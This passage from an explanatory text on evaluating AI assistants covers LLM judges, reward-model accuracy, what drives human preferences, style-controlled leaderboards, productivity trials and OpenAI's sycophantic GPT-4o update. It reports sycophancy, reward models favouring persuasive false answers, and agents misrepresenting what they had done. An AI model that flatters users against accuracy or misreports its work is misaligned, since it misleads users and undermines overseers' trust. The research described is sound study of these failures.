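With the simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred the baseline to the DPO model, while people preferred the DPO model. The samples were small, but the imitation-trained model's win rate was also 11 to 16 points lower when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were.

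This happened even though GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. For the DPO summaries, it matched human choices 70% of the time with the simple prompt and 67% with the concise one, while two people agreed 65% of the time. The simple prompt had the higher agreement rate but the less accurate win rate. This can happen when most of a judge's mistakes favour one side, because only mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the win rate, and then only partly. Checking a judge therefore requires comparing both its individual choices and its win rates with people's.

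Newer LLM judges still often disagree with people. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, collected choices from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on nearly 28,000 pairs from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and a third dataset, excluding prompts with an objectively correct answer. The models' choices matched people's roughly 70% of the time, close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters on different data.

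Some of the disagreements followed a pattern. GPT-5.1 picked responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did, although differences in how the responses handled inappropriate requests probably explain part of this. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both favoured responses that fulfilled such requests less than people did. This could matter a lot on HH-RLHF, where many harmlessness prompts are meant to provoke the model.

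GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users' preferences on academic and legal advice only about 30% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the result is surprising enough to need replication. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal academic advice than the users did, and was more cautious about legal steps such as filing a lawsuit.

In the pancake example, suppose the judge prefers the new assistant's list to the lemon juice response in both orders. The assistant also ranked the stored pair correctly, but that result has nothing to do with the list. The conflict is between the judge and the reward model, which scored the list below the lemon juice response. The reward model may have given the list a lower score because it was trained mostly on plainer responses, or the judge may have favored the list because it was longer. The scores aren't enough to tell which happened,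 so someone who wants pancakes would have to read both responses.

### Does higher pair accuracy lead to a better assistant?

Developers often choose a reward model by its pair accuracy and then use it to improve an assistant. Whether this works depends on how they use the reward model.

It works well when the reward model only has to pick the best of several finished responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test in which a reward model usually has to find the one correct response among four. They then had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from the same assistant, on seven tests covering skills such as maths, programming and factual knowledge. Reward models that were more accurate on *RewardBench 2* also tended to pick better responses (correlation 0.87).

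The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train assistants with reinforcement learning. The starting assistant averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on similar data averaged 60.3. The least accurate reward models gave worse results, but those with accuracies from about 50% to 68.5% produced assistants that did about as well as the DPO version. Some accurate reward models did badly because they came from a different model family than the assistant or were trained on different prompts. Most of these tests have correct answers, so the results are weak evidence of how helpful people would find the assistants.

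Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Pair accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model scores three responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, the order may be perfect, but the assistant gains almost no reward by switching from the worst to the best. Razin and colleagues measure this spread as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to an assistant's likely responses. They prove that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes that minimum ten times longer.

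They tested this by training Pythia 2.8B against several reward models, with another reward model standing in for people's true preferences. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses very similar scores, and it improved the assistant more slowly than several less accurate ones did. Accuracy still matters, because with longer training an inaccurate reward model can make the assistant worse. A perfectly accurate reward model is also always the best choice for picking the best of several finished responses.

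The same experiment also shows why accuracy on stored pairs can mislead. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on stored pairs of responses from other models, and another only on pairs of the assistant's own responses.

| Training pairs for the reward model | Accuracy on stored pairs | Accuracy on the assistant's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs only | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| The assistant's own responses only | 63.0% | 66.0% |

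A developer looking only at the stored pairs would choose the first reward model by a wide margin, although it was worse at judging the assistant's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained assistants poorly and tended to cause over-optimization. Across their reward models, accuracy on stored pairs correlated negatively with the assistant's early improvement (−0.51), while the variance correlated positively (0.83). The negative correlation isn't a general rule, because it comes from only a handful of reward models, including the artificial one with perfect accuracy. In another experiment, with publicly available reward models, the best one differed from assistant to assistant.

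During a single DPO training run, an assistant's accuracy on preference pairs can keep rising after the quality of its responses starts to fall. Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B as it learned from HH-RLHF, and had GPT-4 judge its responses to 500 prompts. At first, the win rate rose along with accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model gave the chosen response a higher probability. Once the model had moved far enough from its starting point, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The error on unseen pairs was still going down at that point, so the usual sign of overfitting was absent. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) likewise shows mathematically that a lower DPO training error doesn't have to mean a higher win rate.

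*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Three of its reward models agreed with people's choices on a private test set 71%, 76% and 81% of the time, and training an assistant against one of them gave better results on four public tests than training against an older reward model. Better reward models can help, and a very low pair accuracy is a good reason to reject a model. But among reasonably accurate models, a lead of a few points on HH-RLHF is a poor guide to which will produce or identify the most helpful assistant.

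A more direct check is to have people compare a few hundred pairs of the new assistant's own responses and measure how often the reward model or judge makes the same choices. This requires some new ratings, but far fewer than rating every new version from scratch would require. The developer needs to repeat the check when the assistant changes substantially, because a reward model that was accurate on the old responses may not be accurate on the new ones.

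## Which qualities of a response win people's preference

People who compare two responses rarely record why they preferred one. A reward model trained on their choices can predict other choices, but its scores don't come with reasons either. To find out which qualities lead to a higher win rate or pair accuracy, a developer has to look for patterns across thousands of choices, such as whether people usually pick the longer response or the one that agrees with them.

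Researchers often start with a list of suspected qualities and test each one, which works only if the list includes the qualities that matter. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a method that first finds the qualities in the data. They applied it to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM and votes from Chatbot Arena.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

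Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which response people choose. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, no number of choices can show whether people want politeness.

The preferences a dataset can measure depend heavily on where its responses came from. Contributors to PRISM and the newer dataset Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted to give four responses with diverse values, so they are similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they recommend something cheap or luxurious. A developer can check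 for such differences before paying people to judge the responses.

The method found 24 qualities in HH-RLHF that a language model could describe reliably, and none concerns headings, bulleted lists or bold text. Anthropic's early models probably used too little formatting for the paired responses to differ much in it. The dataset is therefore little help to a developer who wants to know whether people like formatted responses.

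### How the method finds and tests qualities

Software first turns each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a list that represents how the two responses differ, but a person couldn't tell from the numbers what the differences are.

A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four of them for a typical pair. With so few available, each feature tends to capture a recognisable difference, such as one response refusing while the other complies. A feature's value is positive if the first response shows more of the quality, negative if the second does, and zero if the pair doesn't differ in it.

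To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values and describes what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the smaller model's judgments have a statistically significant correlation with the feature's values. The correlation averaged 0.33 across all features, so the names are approximate. The researchers advise reading some of the pairs before relying on a name.

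The last step tests whether each feature predicts people's choices. With $z$ for the feature's value and $\ell$ for the difference in word count, the model is

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

A computer finds the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that best fit the recorded choices. If $\beta$ is positive, people tended to choose the response with more of the quality, even when both were equally long. Without the $\gamma\ell$ term, $\beta$ would also include the effect of length if longer responses tended to have more of the quality.

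The researchers convert $\beta$ into a change in win rate. A change of −14 points means that, at equal length, a response with the quality beats one without it about 43% of the time and loses about 57%. They test each quality separately, so the effects of overlapping qualities, such as refusing and sounding cautious, can't be added together.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative method. A language model reads individual pairs of responses and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then keeps the principles that best help a model reproduce people's choices. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own on five datasets. Of the top 50 qualities their method found, 43 predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles were broader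 and missed Arena voters' preference for formatting.

### What HH-RLHF and Arena votes reward

The table shows some of the larger effects in the two datasets.

| Dataset | Quality of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs that differ in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
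| HH-RLHF | Ends with a stock question such as "Anything else?" | +8 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of a clarifying question | +7 points | 24% |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 points | 9% |
| Arena | Sounds cautious and noncommittal | −21 points | 22% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |

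The HH-RLHF figures appear to cover both the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of the dataset, because several of the qualities concern harmful requests. Deflecting was often the safer response in the harmlessness half, so the penalty for it may be larger than 14 points among people who wanted help.

The preference for direct advice is in tension with the definition of helpfulness Anthropic had proposed a year earlier, in which a good assistant asks for details when it needs them. The crowdworkers had made up their requests, so they may have had little reason to want a better-tailored answer, and answering a clarifying question meant more typing. Responses with specific details, including well-aimed clarifying questions, still gained 6 points. A developer whose assistant asks good questions should look separately at pairs that contain clarifying questions before treating a low score on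 HH-RLHF as a fault.

These qualities explain the choices in HH-RLHF much less well than the Arena votes. Movva and colleagues measured how well the qualities predicted choices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Arena votes, the qualities scored 0.700 and a reward model scored 0.716, so the qualities captured 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance. On HH-RLHF, they scored 0.587 and the reward model scored 0.789, so they captured only 30%. Most of what the reward model could predict about the crowdworkers' choices therefore depended on something that isn't in the table.

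### Datasets that reward opposite things

To compare five datasets, Movva and colleagues had a model look for the same 12 qualities in 10,000 pairs of responses from each. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Arena and on Reddit, where the responses are people's comments and the choices come from upvotes, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other quality tested. Reddit users rewarded responses that stressed harms and drawbacks, but Community Alignment's raters penalised them.

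Some of this must come from the setting. A Reddit reader can skip a joke and read dozens of other comments, but a crowdworker who asked for advice and got a joke has no other answer to turn to. The people, instructions and topics also differ between datasets, and the comparison can't separate their effects. So a reward model that has learned Arena's preferences may score badly on HH-RLHF without being a worse model, and an average over several datasets can hide opposite results.

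HH-RLHF and Arena conflict most sharply over refusals, which are preferred in HH-RLHF when the request is violent or illegal. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs with the highest values for refusal and found that the refusing model was usually right to refuse, but voters overwhelmingly chose the other response. When they reversed the 1,000 votes with the highest values and recalculated the models' Elo scores, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

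These shifts would be smaller on a leaderboard with more votes per model. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, 50 points is about 7 percentage points of win rate. Each reversal affects only two models, so 1,000 reversals could move 16 such models by 50 points only if they averaged fewer than about 1,800 comparisons each.

Reversing votes also changes what the score means. The original score estimates which model Arena's visitors prefer, while the adjusted one partly reflects the researchers' view of what visitors should have preferred. All four examples printed in the paper are requests for fiction with crude, sexual or disturbing content, and people could reasonably disagree about whether an assistant should refuse some of them. The adjusted score is more useful to a developer who has already decided that the assistant should refuse such requests. Using the same reversal in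 training raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no clear loss on other skills.

### Agreement with the user

In an earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined HH-RLHF for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness, writing quality and agreement with the user's views. They then estimated how much each quality affected people's choice when the others were equal.

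Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was a better one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single quality raised the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. That would be about 12 points on the scale in the table above.

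The result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it may seem, because GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user says they are vegetarian and asks for a recipe, a recipe without meat matches their preferences and is also more helpful. The analysis can't distinguish this from endorsing a user's mistake.

Sharma and colleagues tested that more directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they showed crowdworkers a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception and another that corrected it and explained why. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. A reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive false response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction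 with an explanation above the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false response higher 45% of the time. The false responses were the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary ones would probably be less convincing.

The 23 qualities together predicted about 71% of the choices in pairs held back for testing, nearly as many as Anthropic's largest reward model. The automatically discovered features explained little of HH-RLHF, though the two measures of accuracy aren't directly comparable. One likely reason for the gap is that GPT-4 had read the user's request and could judge whether a response was relevant or true, while Movva and colleagues used embeddings of the responses alone. Their accuracy on HH-RLHF improved a little when they let predictions depend on how the response related to the prompt. Much of what the crowdworkers rewarded may therefore have been how well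 a response suited the request, which no list of general qualities would capture.

### Personality, length and formatting

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, present a tool for measuring which personality traits people's choices favour, such as warmth, confidence or wordiness. A judge model decides which response in each pair shows more of a trait. The tool then calculates

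$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

where relevance is the share of pairs that differ in the trait, and $\kappa$ measures how often people choose the response with more of it, beyond chance. If people choose that response in a share $p$ of those pairs, $\kappa = 2p-1$. Suppose 80% of pairs differ in length and people pick the longer response in 60% of them. Then $\kappa$ is 0.2 and the strength is 0.16.

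Findeis and colleagues found that strength for wordiness in 10,000 Arena conversations. Structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, factual correctness 0.11, confidence 0.10 and conciseness −0.09. Refusals are usually decisive but rare, so refusing had a strength of only −0.05, although it was the most heavily penalised quality in the Arena table. A 31-point penalty in 16% of pairs gives −0.31 × 0.16, or about −0.05.

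How strongly people prefer longer responses also depends on who is judging. In the MultiPref dataset, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of responses. The strength of the preference for wordier responses was 0.30 and 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for both sets of non-experts, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Because everyone judged the same responses, the difference must come from the judges. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely more on rules of thumb.

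The tool can also compare two models. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on Arena was wordier than the public version in nearly every pair (strength 0.97). It also used more bold and italic text (0.96) and a more enthusiastic tone (0.95). Arena's voters favor the first two traits. Enthusiasm probably helped too, since very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time when Arena had a model classify the tone of responses in 2025.

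### Does a winning quality make a response better?

All of these analyses of votes and stored choices find correlations, and a quality can predict choices without causing them. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, probably because people found the emphasis irrelevant. In one pair, someone asked what to wear to a formal event, and the losing response told them to consider renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the planet. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the people judging described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down sustainability where it matters, because it learns from correlations whether or not they are causal.

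A quality that causes people to choose a response may also make it more useful. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a confident answer is better than a vague one if it is correct. A preference for formatting or confidence is a bias only to the extent that people would still choose the response when these qualities didn't help the user.

Movva and colleagues also removed most questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and programming problems, because correctness might largely determine which response people prefer and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their figures therefore apply to advice, opinions and creative writing. The 19-point gain from formatting doesn't show that people would prefer a neatly formatted wrong answer to a maths problem over a plain correct one.

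### When to control for style

Leaderboards can try to remove the effect of style from a model's score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores, and each $z$ is the difference between the responses in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold passages. The difference in length is divided by the total length, $(L_A - L_B)/(L_A + L_B)$, so 40 words against 20 counts as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500. The scores then estimate how the models would compare if their responses had the same length and formatting.

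The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled the differences in the usual way, a response that is longer by one standard deviation gains about 43 Elo points, while the same relative increase in headings gains about 4. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 because responses with lists tend to be longer, so the coefficient included some of the effect of length.

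Formatting looks much less important in the LMSYS calculation than in the analysis by Movva and colleagues, who found a 19-point gain while also holding length constant. They used partly different votes and didn't account for which model wrote each response. If better models also format more, some of their advantage would show up as a benefit of formatting. The LMSYS calculation gives each model its own score, which removes most of this effect.

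Adjusting for style moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. LMSYS describe this as separating style from substance but acknowledge that length may correlate with quality. For example, a response that explains its reasoning is both longer and more likely to be right.

Suppose a new assistant writes responses twice as long as an older one's and wins 60% of comparisons, but only 52% after an adjustment for length. The adjustment is correct if the extra text is padding, but if it covers a second possible cause of the user's problem, the adjustment removes credit for something the user needed. The votes could be identical in both cases, so no analysis of the votes alone can distinguish them.

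An experiment can test whether people prefer longer responses for their length or their content. The developer edits some of the longer responses to remove repetition and decoration but keep all the information, then has people compare each original with its edited version. If they prefer the originals, length itself is winning votes and adjusting for it is justified. If they are indifferent or prefer the shorter versions, the long responses were probably winning because of their content.

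Without such an experiment, whether to adjust scores for style depends on what is being measured. An evaluator comparing the content of models' answers should control for features that are easy to change with an instruction, such as emoji or bold text. The unadjusted score is better for finding out which assistant people will prefer as it comes, because users will see the style too. Warmth is part of the help when someone is upset, so removing its effect would make a test of emotional support less accurate. Publishing both scores shows how much of a model's lead depends on style.

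The right adjustment can also vary with the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site made scores without a style adjustment the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began correcting some votes for a bias towards the response on the left. This is much easier to justify than correcting for length, because position has nothing to do with a response's quality.

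An adjustment based on the average voter won't suit everyone. In Community Alignment, responses in prose lost 48 points to responses with lists, the largest effect in that dataset. Yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of voters preferred paragraphs. For those voters, an assistant that writes in lists is worse than its raw or adjusted score indicates.

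## Whether highly rated assistants help people do better

An assistant can win most of its comparisons, even after a correction for style, and still leave its users no better off. To check for this, researchers have people do a task with an assistant and record both how they rate it and a result that doesn't depend on their opinion, such as whether their code passes hidden tests. If ratings measure helpfulness, people using higher-rated assistants should get better results.

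In a fair test, researchers assign people to assistants at random, because the more popular assistant might otherwise have more skilled users. They also include a group with no assistant, so they can tell whether either assistant helps at all, not only which one helps more.

Average ratings can be higher for assistants that complete more tasks, even if ratings of individual conversations don't show which tasks succeeded. Suppose assistant A completes 80% of its tasks and has an average rating of 5, while B completes 40% and has an average of 4. A is ahead on both measures, but its users might rate conversations just as highly when their tasks fail as when they succeed. Ratings would then help a developer choose between A and B, but not find the conversations in which A failed.

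### Voice assistants that got more done

Users' ratings corresponded fairly well to task results in a May 2026 study of voice assistants. For *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had 776 people each talk to one of seven models for up to ten minutes and rate the conversation from 1 to 6. In 284 of the conversations, the person had a practical task in a simulated system, such as booking a flight or changing a calendar, and software checked how many of the required steps the model completed.

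| Model | Steps completed | Rating for task effectiveness | Overall satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 68% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with separate speech software | 64% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 56% | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Voxtral Small | 44% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 37% | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Ultravox | 30% | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Across the seven models, average progress correlated at 0.87 with average satisfaction. In 18 of the 21 pairs of models, people were more satisfied with the one that completed more steps. But seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.98.

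Qwen3-Omni is the main exception. People completed 50% more steps with GPT-4o-mini-audio, yet they rated Qwen3-Omni slightly higher, even for how effectively it helped with the task. The difference in ratings is small enough to be chance, but the difference in progress probably isn't. Among dissatisfied users of GPT-4o-mini-audio, 31% complained that its voice or language kept changing, compared with 7% across all the models. This irritation may have lowered its ratings despite the greater progress.

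The study probably overstates how closely ratings follow results in ordinary use, because participants could watch an on-screen panel that tracked the model's progress and earned an extra dollar if they completed the task. Someone who asks an assistant at home to send a message may not learn for days that it was never sent. Still, Ferreira and colleagues found similar evidence in real use of the cooking and DIY assistant. Users who finished their tasks gave it the highest ratings, an average of 4.17 out of 5.

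The link between ratings and task success can disappear when the raters are outsiders reading a transcript. In *GAUGE* (2026), a human panel rated 150 conversations in which AI agents carried out tasks for simulated users. The panel's satisfaction had a rank correlation of −0.15 with verified task success, too weak to distinguish from no relationship. The agents had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated 5 or higher out of 7. The panel members agreed with one another well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), so careless rating doesn't explain the result. A conversation can look polite and competent even if the agent never made the booking, and these raters didn't depend on the booking themselves.

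*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, reports that some simulated users were dissatisfied with fully completed tasks, and that some failures looked like successes because the agent misrepresented what it had done. A simulated user's satisfaction is only a model's prediction of how a person would react, so this is weaker evidence about people than real users' reactions would be.

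### Programmers and the model they liked less

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programmers prefer the models that make them faster. Its 243 participants, about 80% of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others used one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Hidden tests checked whether each solution worked.

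The researchers recorded how often people accepted suggested code and how often they copied code from the chat, two signs of preference that companies can easily collect. Afterwards, participants rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The table's time and helpfulness figures combine the suggestion and chat versions of each model. People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat responses copied | Helpfulness rating |
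|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b saved people about a minute per task and CodeLlama-7b saved them no time, but people liked the 7b model better on all three measures. Participants' comments suggest why. More than half of those who commented on CodeLlama-34b's suggestions complained that they didn't fit the context of their work, compared with about a third for the 7b model. CodeLlama-34b also took about ten seconds to respond in chat, compared with five for the 7b model, which annoyed people but didn't significantly slow their work.

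Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few models, especially since GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table. The gap in accepted suggestions between the two CodeLlama models and the time CodeLlama-34b saved compared with no AI could both be due to chance. CodeLlama-34b's advantage over the 7b model in chat is more certain, at 23% with an interval of 3% to 39%. The study does show that a slow or clumsy assistant can be more useful than one that people prefer.

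Whether programmers kept the code they had accepted matched the results better. The researchers checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later, and found that programmers kept those from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Keeping the code takes more thought than pressing a key to accept it, and a developer can record it just as easily.

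Fixed tests can also exaggerate differences in how much models help people. GPT-3.5's score on a standard set of coding problems was 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b's, but people using GPT-3.5 in chat were only about 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the models significantly increased the number of tasks people completed in the 35 minutes they had.

### Feeling faster and being faster

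People can also be wrong about whether an assistant helped them at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one, with equal probability.

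Before starting, they predicted that AI would reduce the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced the time by 20%. AI had actually increased the time by 19%, with an interval of 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning were no more accurate, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%.

The programmers had reported the time for each task themselves, so they weren't necessarily bad at noticing how long things took. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to estimate the time saved by imagining how long the task would have taken without it. Users who fill in productivity surveys have the same problem. The trial avoided this problem by comparing the average times for two randomly chosen sets of tasks.

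The slowdown is out of date. It applied to early-2025 tools and to people who knew large, demanding projects very well. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced the returning programmers' time by 18% and the new ones' by 4%. The intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include no change.

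METR considers even these figures unreliable, and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. If AI halves the time for half of someone's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, but they submit only the rest, the trial will show no time saved. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Some programmers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models substantially speed up developers.

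Refusing paid work rather than giving up AI is a much stronger sign of preference than a thumbs up. It is some evidence that the tools help, but the first trial shows why nobody should use people's enthusiasm to estimate how much they help. In May, METR (2026) similarly warned that answers to its own survey on the value of AI at work may not match reality, and that surveys have generally reported larger productivity gains than experiments in real workplaces.

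### Accuracy and approval

A response that corrects a mistake can be valuable even if it saves no time, but people may not enjoy the correction. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this at Duke University with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be extremely agreeable. The fourth had no special instructions.

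All four versions scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version, 45% for the mildly agreeable one and 9% for the extremely agreeable one.

In the first experiment with people, 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, their average satisfaction was 3.76 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the ordinary one. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy. The two agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary one was already very agreeable. On one test, it sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

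In the second experiment, a different group of 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. The emails improved by an average of 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but final quality did not differ detectably between versions. After adjustment for the first drafts, emails written with the accuracy-first version scored 0.03 points higher than those written with the ordinary one, with an interval from 0.13 lower to 0.18 higher.

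This doesn't prove that the versions were equally useful, because the experiment can't rule out an advantage of 0.18 points, about 60% of the average improvement. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, graded the emails, and it may have missed differences that a customer service agent or a landlord would notice. No group revised without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

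The evidence for a gap between accuracy and approval is also indirect, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions with a simulated user, but measured satisfaction in discussions that had no right answer. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it. If it was the latter, a developer could make the model more tactful without making it less accurate.

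Other experiments that Naveed and Fain cite did find harm. In one by Bo and colleagues, a sycophantic assistant could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic responses about personal conflicts made people more confident that they were right and less willing to reconcile.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is a clear case of a developer relying too much on user approval. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of the model's memory of past conversations, more recent data, and an extra training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

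Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed tests of its personality, general usefulness, and skills such as maths and coding. The results generally looked good, as did those of a small user test that measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of responses, and how much people used the model.

None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. Besides a general sense that something was off, some testers worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions when all the numbers were good, and it chose to release it.

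The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem. The model was flattering users, encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The stored tests and the user feedback both failed to reveal the fault, for different reasons. None of the stored tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could pass them all. Sycophancy did affect the user test, but it raised the score if users enjoyed being flattered. The user test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A high score was therefore to be expected whether or not the responses had improved, as when an assistant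 is scored by its own reward model. Older data contained warning signs, since agreement with the user's views also predicted which responses people chose in HH-RLHF.

OpenAI has not published figures for any of this, and it describes its explanation of the cause as an early assessment, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have mattered less than the other changes. But it called the decision to release "the wrong call". It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good.

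OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user may enjoy one compliment from an assistant that praises everything, but after a month its praise is worthless. Users can report this once they notice it, but a test that records only their first few reactions ends too early to include those reports.

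### Thumbs up for conversations that may mislead

Later satisfaction is a better guide only if users eventually find out that something went wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give some evidence on this from real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. (The lead author, Mrinank Sharma, also led the earlier study of sycophancy in HH-RLHF.)

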